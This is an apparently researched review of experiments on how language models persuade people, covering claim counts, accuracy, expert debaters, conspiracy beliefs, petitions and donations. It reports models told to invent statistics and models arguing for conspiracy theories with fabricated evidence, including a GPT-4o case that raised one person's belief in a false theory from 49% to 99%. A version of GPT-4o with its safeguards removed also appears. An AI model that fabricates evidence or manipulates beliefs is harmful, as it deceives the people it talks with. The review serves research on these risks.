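In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt was to use plenty of facts and evidence. Three others were to tell stories, to show that other people agree with the position (norms), and to connect the position to the listener's moral values (moral reframing). In deep canvassing, the model draws out the listener's own views before arguing. The seventh prompt described a mixture of techniques from UK Parliament debates, and the eighth let the model choose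 freely among all the strategies.

| Instruction | Effect compared with the plain instruction, all studies (points) | Same comparison, final study (points) | Claims per conversation, final study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice of strategy | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Parliamentary debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Plain instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
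| Stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from the plain instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this does not make them poor strategies for people to use. Deep canvassing, for example, depends on making the listener feel heard, and a model may be bad at that.

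Models can evidently persuade people with very few facts, although adding facts makes them more persuasive. Deep canvassing, the least successful instruction, still moved opinion by about 6.8 points (8.34 − 1.53), so most of the effect remained. In one set of conversations, models using deep canvassing made an average of only 0.88 claims.

Personalization added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, though many researchers had expected it to be powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three versions. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The others also used details such as age, party and ideology, either to train the model or to train a second model that chose among its replies. Each version added less than one point.

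### How much of the difference claims account for

Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with so few instructions to compare, the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anything from negligible to nearly perfect.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. To calculate this, they compared how well three statistical models predicted people's final opinions. The baseline used only the initial opinion and the study. The second added the number of claims expected in each experimental condition, meaning each combination of model, prompt, training and personalization. The third also added the best available prediction of opinion change in that condition. In effect, the share explained is

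(R² with claims − R² of baseline) / (R² of best prediction − R² of baseline)

where R² is the proportion of variation that a model predicts. With invented values of 0.600 for the baseline, 0.611 with claims and 0.625 for the best prediction, the share is 0.011 / 0.025, or 44%. The figure therefore describes differences between conditions. It does not mean that facts produced 44% of the persuasion. Among models that kept their developers' own post-training, such as GPT-4o and Grok 3, the share was 75%.

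In the final study, the plain instruction produced 4.3 claims and the information prompt produced 17.5 more. At the estimated 0.30 points per claim, the information prompt should have added about 5.2 points, but it added 2.8. Additional claims may matter less when there are already many.

By contrast, the estimate is too low for reward modelling, a method in which a second model picks, from at least 12 candidate replies, the one it predicts will be most persuasive. Reward modelling made two Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, enough to account for about a third of a point. The second model must have been selecting for something besides the number of facts.

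The norms prompt is a clearer exception. In the final study it produced about twelve claims, roughly as many as the debate prompt and the free choice of strategy, but it was the only one of the three that was less persuasive than the plain instruction. It was 2.8 points less persuasive than free choice, a difference as large as the gain from the information prompt in that study. Perhaps its claims were mostly about who supports a policy, which gives people little reason to think the policy is good.

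### Accuracy fell where persuasion rose

Most of the claims were accurate. The automated checker scored 81% of them above 50 out of 100. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Under the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the information prompt lowered accuracy from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Reward modelling lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 points.

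People can hear more true claims even when a smaller share of the claims is accurate. With the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, about 16 of them accurate and 10 inaccurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than 10, at most 8 of them accurate and about 2 inaccurate. The information prompt therefore roughly doubled the number of accurate claims and at least quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones.

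Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, prompt, training and personalization. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

The evidence favours the view that false claims are a side effect of asking for many facts, rather than the reason for the extra persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 facts may run out of accurate ones. False claims could also add persuasion themselves, perhaps because a model that can invent facts can always produce one that suits its case. But among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The researchers also told Llama 3.1 405B to use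 fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Models can also become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

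### Invented statistics

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested fabrication more directly in a small experiment. Thirty-three people debated GPT-4o-mini on questions such as whether internet access is a basic human right. Each person defended their initial opinion in four debates, each against a different version of the model, and also read two written arguments. They rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after.

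One version of the model was told to use realistic-looking statistics with sources, and was allowed to invent them. Another was given the participant's demographic details and personality scores. In the mixed version, one copy of the model planned how to appeal to the participant, a second produced statistics to match, and a third wrote the reply. In a debate about moderating social media, the second copy cited a survey by the "Digital Safety Institute" on users' support for moderation.

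| Version | Average shift towards the model's side (7-point scale) | People who shifted towards the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, no special strategy | 0.78 | 43% |
| Debate, invented statistics | 0.82 | 44% |
| Debate, personal details | 0.48 | 34% |
| Debate, mixed | 1.15 | 51% |
| Written argument by a person | 0.83 | 32% |
| Written argument by the model | 0.72 | 46% |

Invented statistics alone made almost no difference. Timm and colleagues conclude that the mixed version was more persuasive than the human-written arguments, but each percentage in the table has a margin of error of 16 or 17 points, so the difference between 51% and 32% could be due to chance. The mixed version also had more opportunity to plan its replies, which could have helped it even without false figures. No version used only real statistics, so the experiment can't show whether invented ones work better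 or worse.

Timm and colleagues suggest that many of the invented statistics didn't address what participants cared about. When a participant argued for making companies disclose their effect on the climate, the model cited what compliance would cost those companies, which is unlikely to persuade someone who wants such rules. The model also relied on only one or two key statistics, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model supplies twenty.

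### Models against expert persuaders

If the number of claims matters, models have an advantage over people because they write faster than anyone can type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this advantage in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments concerned ten UK policy positions. Participants chatted with either a person or a model, without knowing which. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were all told to argue using information. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

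The human opponents included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. Another group came from a tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to persuade strangers. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The top persuaders in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

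| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, the highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, below the models' average of 13.9. The models led on all ten issues. Their lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

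For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the model and see how it had been prompted. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the model would have written instead. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. They became about one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

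### Slowing the models down

The researchers then added a constrained condition, in which models had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long as a debater before sending them. The targets were 51 words and 92 seconds, whereas unconstrained models wrote 294 words almost instantly.

The models did not keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit each day. If E is the target average, M is the average so far and p is the share of the conversations already collected, the next day's limit is

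(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words per message over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average to 51. In practice, the messages averaged 55 words.

| | Unconstrained models | Constrained models | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds before each message | Under 1 | 92 | 110 |
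| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 5 |

(The debaters' claim count is implied by the reported rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%.)

The constraint made the models 4.2 points less persuasive, which eliminated their lead over the coached debaters. Constrained models and debaters had the same average effect, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

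Participants also rated their partner's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, with both ratings falling by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by 6 or 7 points. This difference is what one would expect if the constraint mainly removed information.

The total number of claims seems to matter more than how tightly they are packed. Constrained conversations persuaded less than unconstrained ones, even though the model made more claims per hundred words (3.4 versus 1.9). The model wrote about 350 words in a constrained conversation and about 1,900 in an unconstrained one.

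### Claim counts across people and models

Hackenburg and colleagues also plotted the average persuasive effect of 13 groups of human persuaders and models against the average number of claims each group made. The scale for claims was logarithmic, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims predicted 75%. They take this to suggest that persuasion depends on how many claims a speaker makes, whether or not the claims are true.

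Participants barely noticed inaccuracy. There was almost no correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This is unsurprising, since they had no time to look anything up and would have needed to know the facts already to spot errors.

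The difference between 89% and 75% is weak evidence that accuracy matters little. Groups that make many claims also make many accurate ones, so the two counts are hard to separate with only 13 points. Errors by the automated checker would also weaken the relationship between accurate claims and persuasion, even if only true claims persuaded people. Stronger evidence is that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with opinion change.

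### Is the number of claims the cause?

The fit of 0.89 is strong, but it is based on averages for 13 groups, so it doesn't show how well the number of claims predicts an individual's change of mind. The groups also differ in many other ways. Models write more than people, reply faster and make fewer spelling mistakes, so any of these differences would correlate with persuasion about as closely as the number of claims does.

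The researchers report a fit of 0.89 among people alone and 0.90 among models alone. But the fit for people uses only four groups: ordinary people, tournament performers, and debaters before and after coaching. With four points, a fit at least this good would occur about 6% of the time even if there were no relationship. The groups also differ in skill, and a skilled persuader may both cite more facts and argue better in other ways.

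Because participants were assigned at random, constraining the AI models shows that something about the models' output caused their lead. But the constrained messages were shorter, arrived later and contained fewer claims, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. When the researchers entered claims and words in the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This helps distinguish the number of claims from message length, but longer messages also contain more reasoning, which a count of fact-checkable claims misses.

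Another reason speed may matter is that, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. Someone who waits a minute and a half for 55 words has time to think of a reply, but someone who receives 294 words at once may still be reading.

The coached debaters provide some evidence that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. They were as persuasive as the constrained models while making fewer than half as many claims. A statistical analysis that adjusted for the number of claims gave similar evidence when it included the constrained models, with people 1.4 points more persuasive than the AI models, just short of statistical significance. Without the constrained models, the AI models were 0.9 points more persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance.

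The experiments that compared prompts have a similar weakness. They assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts did cause the differences in persuasion, but telling a model to use facts also changes the tone, structure and length of its messages. The most direct test is to remove the facts from a dialogue and change as little else as possible.

The number of claims probably contributes to persuasion. Evidence for this comes from the information prompt, the constraint, the differences among people, and participants' own reports of how much they learned. The size of the contribution is much less certain, because persuasion changed a good deal with both the norms prompt and reward modelling while the number of claims hardly changed.

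### Three explanations for the effect of claims

Even if making more claims does make AI more persuasive, it is not clear why. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations and say they cannot distinguish between them with their data.

The first is that each claim shifts opinion a little further. If so, later claims must count for much less than earlier ones. Constrained models moved opinion by about 9.7 points with 12 claims, or 0.8 points per claim, while the next 25 claims added 4.2 points, or less than 0.2 each.

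Another possibility is that one fitting claim does most of the work, and a longer list is more likely to include it. If each claim has an independent probability q of being the kind that would convince a particular listener, the probability that at least one of n claims does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With an illustrative q of 0.1, the probability is 72% for 12 claims and 98% for 37. This would explain why the benefit levels off. But if a fitting claim were so valuable, personalization should have helped more, because models given a participant's own reasons for their view should have found such a claim more easily. Personalization added less than half a point. The models may have used the information poorly. In the debate about climate rules, the model's statistics didn't address the participant's concern, even though the participant had written out an opinion beforehand.

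The last possibility is that people use the number of claims as a cue, like the teenager in Petty and Cacioppo's example of the cigarette advertisement. The finding that inaccurate claims persuade as well as accurate ones doesn't establish this, because false claims can also persuade people who weigh them but cannot check them. The norms prompt is evidence against people relying on number alone, because its dozen claims should then have impressed them as much as any other dozen.

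An experiment could separate the effects of the number, strength and relevance of claims by varying each one while keeping message length and speed the same. Participants would first write down their main concern about an issue. In a pilot study, the researchers would test claims one at a time on other people and class them as strong or weak by whether they shift opinion. They would fill out the shorter messages with neutral text and deliver every message at the same pace.

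| Message | If claims add up | If one fitting claim does the work | If quantity is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong claim about the participant's concern | Small effect | Large effect | Small effect |
| Twelve strong claims about other matters | Large effect | Small effect | Large effect |
| Twelve weak claims about other matters | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Large effect |

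The answer may well be a mixture and could vary between people. People who know the subject might respond only to the strong claims, while those with no interest in it might respond to all twelve weak ones.

### Donations

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans* used real money, because people can change a rating on a screen without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, or a model on an unrelated subject.

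People who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Part of Claude's lead came from persuading more people to give, but a larger part came from bigger gifts among those who gave.

This result shows that the models' advantage extends to a small but real decision. It is weaker evidence about the number of facts, because Claude was told to explain concretely what a donation achieves, which is a particular kind of information, and this experiment had no constrained version. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and help with planning how to give. But as the researchers acknowledge, people who have been convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly. They also cite earlier work in which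 information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the best strategy for changing opinions may not be the best for changing behaviour.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. In the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people rated their views a second time, five to ten months after the conversation. The table gives the effects for the conversations covered by this follow-up.

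| | Immediate effect (points) | Effect after 5 to 10 months (points) | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 85% of the models' effect had disappeared. The rest was still detectable, and it was 1.5 points larger than people's effect. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new choice about another £1 bonus four and a half months later. An earlier follow-up in *The levers of political persuasion* found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so much of the fading seems to happen early.

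The follow-up also provides some evidence on whether people use the number of claims as a cue. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that opinions based on a cue fade faster than opinions based on weighing the arguments. If long lists of facts persuaded people only by looking impressive, the models' effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders, who used far fewer facts. It did not, which counts somewhat against the cue explanation. But the human persuaders' effect at follow-up is too uncertain to show how much of it lasted, and their listeners may have relied on other cues.

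## Does AI persuasion still work without evidence?

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of persuasion because many psychologists had concluded that evidence barely affects people who believe them. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with a model that argued against it. In one experiment, their belief fell about 17 points more on a 100-point scale than the belief of people who chatted about something else. In another, the difference was about 13 points. The effect persisted two months later.

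The model gave plenty of facts in those conversations, but it was also patient and replied to each person's own reasons, and participants had read that it was neutral. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed these possible causes of persuasion one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults.

### Eight versions of the same conversation

Each participant described a conspiracy theory and explained what made it convincing. Common choices were the assassination of John F. Kennedy, a cover-up of alien contact and the attacks of 11 September 2001. GPT-4 condensed the answer into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The analysis kept only people whose rating was at least 50, and their average was 82. After three rounds of chat with GPT-4, participants rated the same sentence again.

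The first experiment had 1,290 participants and eight versions. The differences in the table are adjusted for how strongly participants believed the theory at the start.

| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from the standard version (95% interval) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 | – | 26.2 |
| No facts | The model could not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) | 7.1 |
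| Inform only | The model had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to +4.9) | 33.2 |
| Short replies | The model kept its replies as short as possible | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to +6.9) | 17.7 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to +4.9) | 28.0 |
| Announced aim | Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to +2.5) | 27.0 |
| General summary | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to +6.1) | 27.1 |
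| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before explaining it in detail | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to +3.4) | 28.7 |

Only the ban on facts made a detectable difference. Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 5.7% after the conversation without facts. The last two versions tested whether the original result was an artefact of measurement. For example, people might have accepted that one piece of their evidence was wrong but still believed the theory. The effect was just as large when the statement they rated did not mention that evidence.

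Some of the 3.8 points may not be due to persuasion, because the first experiment had no control group. In the second experiment, people who talked with a model about pets, firefighters or the American medical system also lowered their ratings, by 1.4 points. Subtracting 1.4 from both figures leaves 9.5 points for the standard version and 2.4 for the version without facts, about a quarter as much. The effect of the version without facts could be close to zero, since the 95% interval for the 3.8 starts at 1.4.

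This is a much larger loss than in the earlier experiments on British politics, where models that made very few factual claims kept most of their effect. One likely reason is that people can change their minds about a policy because of their values or priorities, whereas who killed Kennedy is a question of fact. The ban in *Just the Facts* was also broader than its name implies. It covered counterevidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking and every other strategy based on reason, though the model still had to say that it thought the theory was false. The result therefore can't separate the effect of removing evidence from that of removing reasoning.

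The results for the six versions that made no detectable difference also need caution, because each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 6 to 7 points, more than half the standard effect. Announcing the aim, for example, could have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points, based on its interval. Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97% that each of the six versions kept at least half the standard effect. So none of these features seems indispensable, but several could contribute to the effect. The experiment also changed them one at a time, and an openly persuasive debate with short replies might do worse than any of those three changes alone.

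### One message instead of a conversation

The second experiment had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after a single message. After adjusting for initial belief and subtracting the change in the control group, the two effects were 13.1 and 10.3 points:

10.3 / 13.1 = 79%

The 95% interval for this share is 58% to 101%, so conversation may add a fair amount or nothing. This roughly matches the earlier finding that a 200-word message from GPT-4o had about two-thirds of the effect of a political conversation.

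The experiment removed the chance to reply and any rapport that builds up over several turns, but the model still wrote each message for one person and addressed the reasons that person had given. The result therefore doesn't show that a generic leaflet would work as well.

### What the model said instead of facts

To see how the model argued when it was forbidden to use facts, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the first message of each conversation on 16 persuasive strategies, which they combined into five groups. Compared with the standard version's messages, those without facts scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on factual rebuttal and 0.8 lower on citing sources and experts, but 1.8 higher on stories and metaphors and 0.6 higher on appeals to empathy and harm. The model encouraged people to think about those affected, such as the victims and first responders of 11 September, in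 91% of the messages without facts and 54% of the standard ones.

The version without facts therefore differed from the standard one in two ways, and the added stories may have contributed to its weaker effect. People might find a parable about false beliefs patronising, for instance. The statistical analysis suggests that the stories explain only a small part of the difference. With the version and the other strategies held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in factual rebuttal was associated with a 4.9-point larger fall in belief, and the same increase in citing sources with a 3.2-point larger fall. For stories, it was associated with a 1.1-point smaller fall, which was compatible with no effect. On these estimates, the added stories would account for about 1.4 points of the difference between the versions.

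These estimates are shaky, however. The researchers planned the content analysis after the experiment and did not randomly assign how much rebuttal each message contained. The analysis also predicts a 16-point loss from the change in strategies, but the actual loss was about 8 points. The prediction is probably too high because the messages without facts fell far outside the range of the others, so the calculation extends a trend well past most of the data. A cleaner experiment would have replaced the facts with neutral conversation.

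The evidence about rapport is better, because two of the randomized versions reduced it sharply. The model's first messages scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport and common ground when it had only to inform, and 1.1 lower when it had to be brief. Neither version was detectably less effective, so a friendly manner does not seem to cause the change in these beliefs.

Reasoning may matter as well as facts. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims from the messages, and another model sorted them by type. Some were concrete facts, for example that the flag on the moon had a rod along its top edge. Others were inferences, for example that a faked landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. Belief fell by 1.5 points more for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of inferences in a conversation. It fell by 2.0 points less for the same increase in the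 share of moral and political statements. Those statements need not have caused the smaller falls, because a person with a firmer or more political belief may prompt the model to make more of them.

### Participants' reasons and their trust in AI

After the first experiment, participants whose belief had fallen wrote a sentence or two about what they found persuasive, and the others explained why they were not persuaded. GPT-4o categorized 1,058 of these answers, excluding those from the version without facts. The persuaded participants mostly cited facts and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. The unpersuaded participants complained of shallow answers and too little evidence, and some thought the AI was biased.

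People do not always know why they changed their minds, and they may cite the facts because that is a more respectable reason than how clever the AI sounded. The question also directed their attention to content by asking what they had found persuasive about the AI's comments. Their answers fit the experimental result but would be weak evidence without it.

Trust in AI was easier to measure because participants rated it from 1 to 7 before the conversation. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants. The effect was 2.1 points larger for each additional point of trust. Even people one standard deviation below average in trust lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group, compared with 17.4 points for people one standard deviation above average. Trust seems to increase the effect, but because it wasn't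 randomly assigned, some other difference between trusting and distrustful people could explain part of the pattern.

### Why did shorter replies do no harm?

Short replies cut the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and removed about a third of the claims. If the number of claims persuades people, this should have weakened the effect. In the experiment with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues constrained models so that they made about 12 claims instead of 37, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points.

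The two results may be less contradictory than they seem, because the reductions differ in size. Suppose that the loss of persuasion is proportional to the fall in the natural logarithm of the number of claims, so that halving the claims always costs the same amount. The falls are

ln(37 / 12) = 1.13

ln(26.2 / 17.7) = 0.39

If a fall of 1.13 costs 4.2 points, a fall of 0.39 should cost

4.2 × (0.39 / 1.13) ≈ 1.5 points

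The comparison between short and standard replies could reliably detect only differences of nearly 7 points or more, so it would almost certainly have missed a loss of 1.5 points.

This calculation is rough because one experiment measured opinions on policy, the other measured belief in conspiracy theories, and the researchers counted claims in different ways. The 4.2 points may also overstate the effect of the missing claims, because the constraint changed more than their number. Belief actually fell by 2.7 points more with short replies, and a loss of 1.5 points is only just inside the 95% interval. The calculation therefore shows that the results can be reconciled, but not that the explanation is right.

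The single message contained 19.0 claims, compared with 44.1 in the full conversation. The same formula predicts a loss of 3.1 points, and the observed loss was 2.8. This close match could easily be luck, because using a single message also removed the conversation, and the interval for the loss runs from slightly below zero to 5.7 points.

Across 1,963 of the same conversations, the number of concrete factual claims had no relationship with the fall in belief, which counts against a simple effect of quantity. The estimate was almost exactly zero points per claim, and the interval excludes anything above about 0.1, compared with 0.30 points per claim in the political experiments. But the conspiracy figure compares individual conversations, and a model may produce more facts for people who raise more objections, which would hide a real effect.

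*Just the Facts* suggests that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than presenting more of it. When told to be brief, the model kept most of its factual rebuttal and cut the social material. In this setting, it also had the exact reasons it needed to answer. Once it has answered them, ten more claims may add little, which would fit the idea that one fitting claim produces most of the persuasive effect.

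### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

If people respond to evidence, a model defending a false theory should be less persuasive, because there is less good evidence for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested for this truth advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, initially rating it between 25 and 75, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. An automated check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

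In all but one of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the other experiment, the instructions told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table counts a claim as false if an automated fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
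|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

When the models were allowed to lie, they were not consistently more persuasive arguing for the truth than against it. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to argue for them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

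One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Standard GPT-4o agreed and supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation then rebutted the false claims, and the participant's confidence dropped to 10%. Such corrections generally worked, lowering belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to below where it had started. But participants had also just learned that the first AI might have deceived them, which gave them a reason to reconsider besides the new evidence.

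Together with the ablation, these results suggest that AI needs to offer something that looks like evidence to persuade people, but that in a short conversation the soundness of that evidence matters much less. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, although a comparison pooling all four experiments points the other way. People who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction it argued.

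GPT-4o did not need false claims to persuade people either. It was less persuasive when it had to be accurate, partly because it did not argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. In the others, it still had 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o. A model can lead people to a false conclusion by presenting true but suggestive facts without their context, such as a real government secret from another decade, and checking each claim separately would not catch this.

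Stafford argues that it is good news for human rationality that models persuade with facts instead of psychological tricks, and that people will stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. That may happen over years of use, but there was little sign of it within a single conversation in these experiments, since people trusted AI *more* after a model had argued for a conspiracy theory.

Two other results give him some support. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the conversations where the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% of those where it argued for one. In the fourth, people wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for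 one, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, though the posts were never published.

### Voters, stories and moral appeals

Lin and colleagues also tested the effect of removing facts, this time in conversations with voters. Models talked to people about the candidates in the 2024 US presidential race and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Stafford describes the shift in the American race as small. *Just the Facts* reports that in Canada and Poland, the models became dramatically less persuasive when the researchers kept them from using factual claims. Choosing a candidate involves loyalty and values as well as facts, so this suggests that the result for conspiracy theories was not limited to factual questions.

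Emotional and narrative messages have done poorly by comparison. In the political experiments described earlier, telling a model to use stories or appeal to moral values made it no more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and the conspiracy conversations that relied on stories and empathy barely worked. The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected research groups, because David Rand is an author of the conspiracy, voter and British political studies. All of them also tested stories told by a model, and listeners may respond differently to a person describing a real experience of their own.

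### Petitions and donations

These experiments measured what people believe or prefer, but evidence seems to matter less for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real campaigns, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could sign a petition by entering their name and email address on a separate website, and only completed signatures counted. The control group talked to a model about a neutral topic.

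In the first of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points and the average bonus donation by 8 pence. In the second, it raised signing by 19.7 points. As usual, instructing the model to give information about the issue changed attitudes more than other instructions did. In the first experiment, it increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it did not increase signing more than other instructions did. Signing rose by 12 points with the instruction to give information and 13 points without it.

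The second experiment compared eight strategies, including arousing emotion, asking people to imagine regretting inaction, and describing them as the kind of person who acts.

| Strategy | Increase in petition signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

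Information was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting people to sign petitions. Some of the other strategies got people to sign without significantly changing their attitudes. Participants' reports of how much they had learned closely tracked the effects on attitudes (r = 0.85) but not on signing (r = −0.16).

Hackenburg and colleagues plausibly suggest that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who had not supported the campaign, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. Someone who already supports nuclear disarmament does not need facts about warheads to sign and may only need to be asked. Claude's success at raising donations with concrete information fits this explanation less neatly, although information about what a gift would achieve is closer to a reason to act than to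 an argument about the issue.

Facts may still help get people to act. Providing information raised petition signing by 16.2 points, about two-thirds of the largest increase, and the experiment had no version designed to remove facts. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes it hard to find a correlation between those effects and anything else. Signing a petition is also a small step, and participants were paid to stay in the conversation.

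In all eight strategies, the model was trying to get the person to sign. The request itself may account for much of the effect, whatever arguments surround it. To test this, researchers would need to add a conversation in which the model asks people to sign without giving a reason.

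## Does fluent wording make people believe a claim?

Almost everything a language model writes is fluent, including messages that persuade no one. For example, fluency alone did little in conversations about conspiracy theories where Costello and colleagues barred GPT-4 from using evidence or reasoning. Fluent wording might still make a claim more believable, and testing this requires changing the wording while keeping the claims the same.

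### Ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists have used single statements to test whether a claim seems truer when it is easier to read. Reber and Schwarz, for example, changed only the colour of the letters and found an effect of an eighth of a standard deviation. If judgements follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that the easier to read of two equally plausible statements would seem truer about 54% of the time, instead of the 50% expected with no effect.

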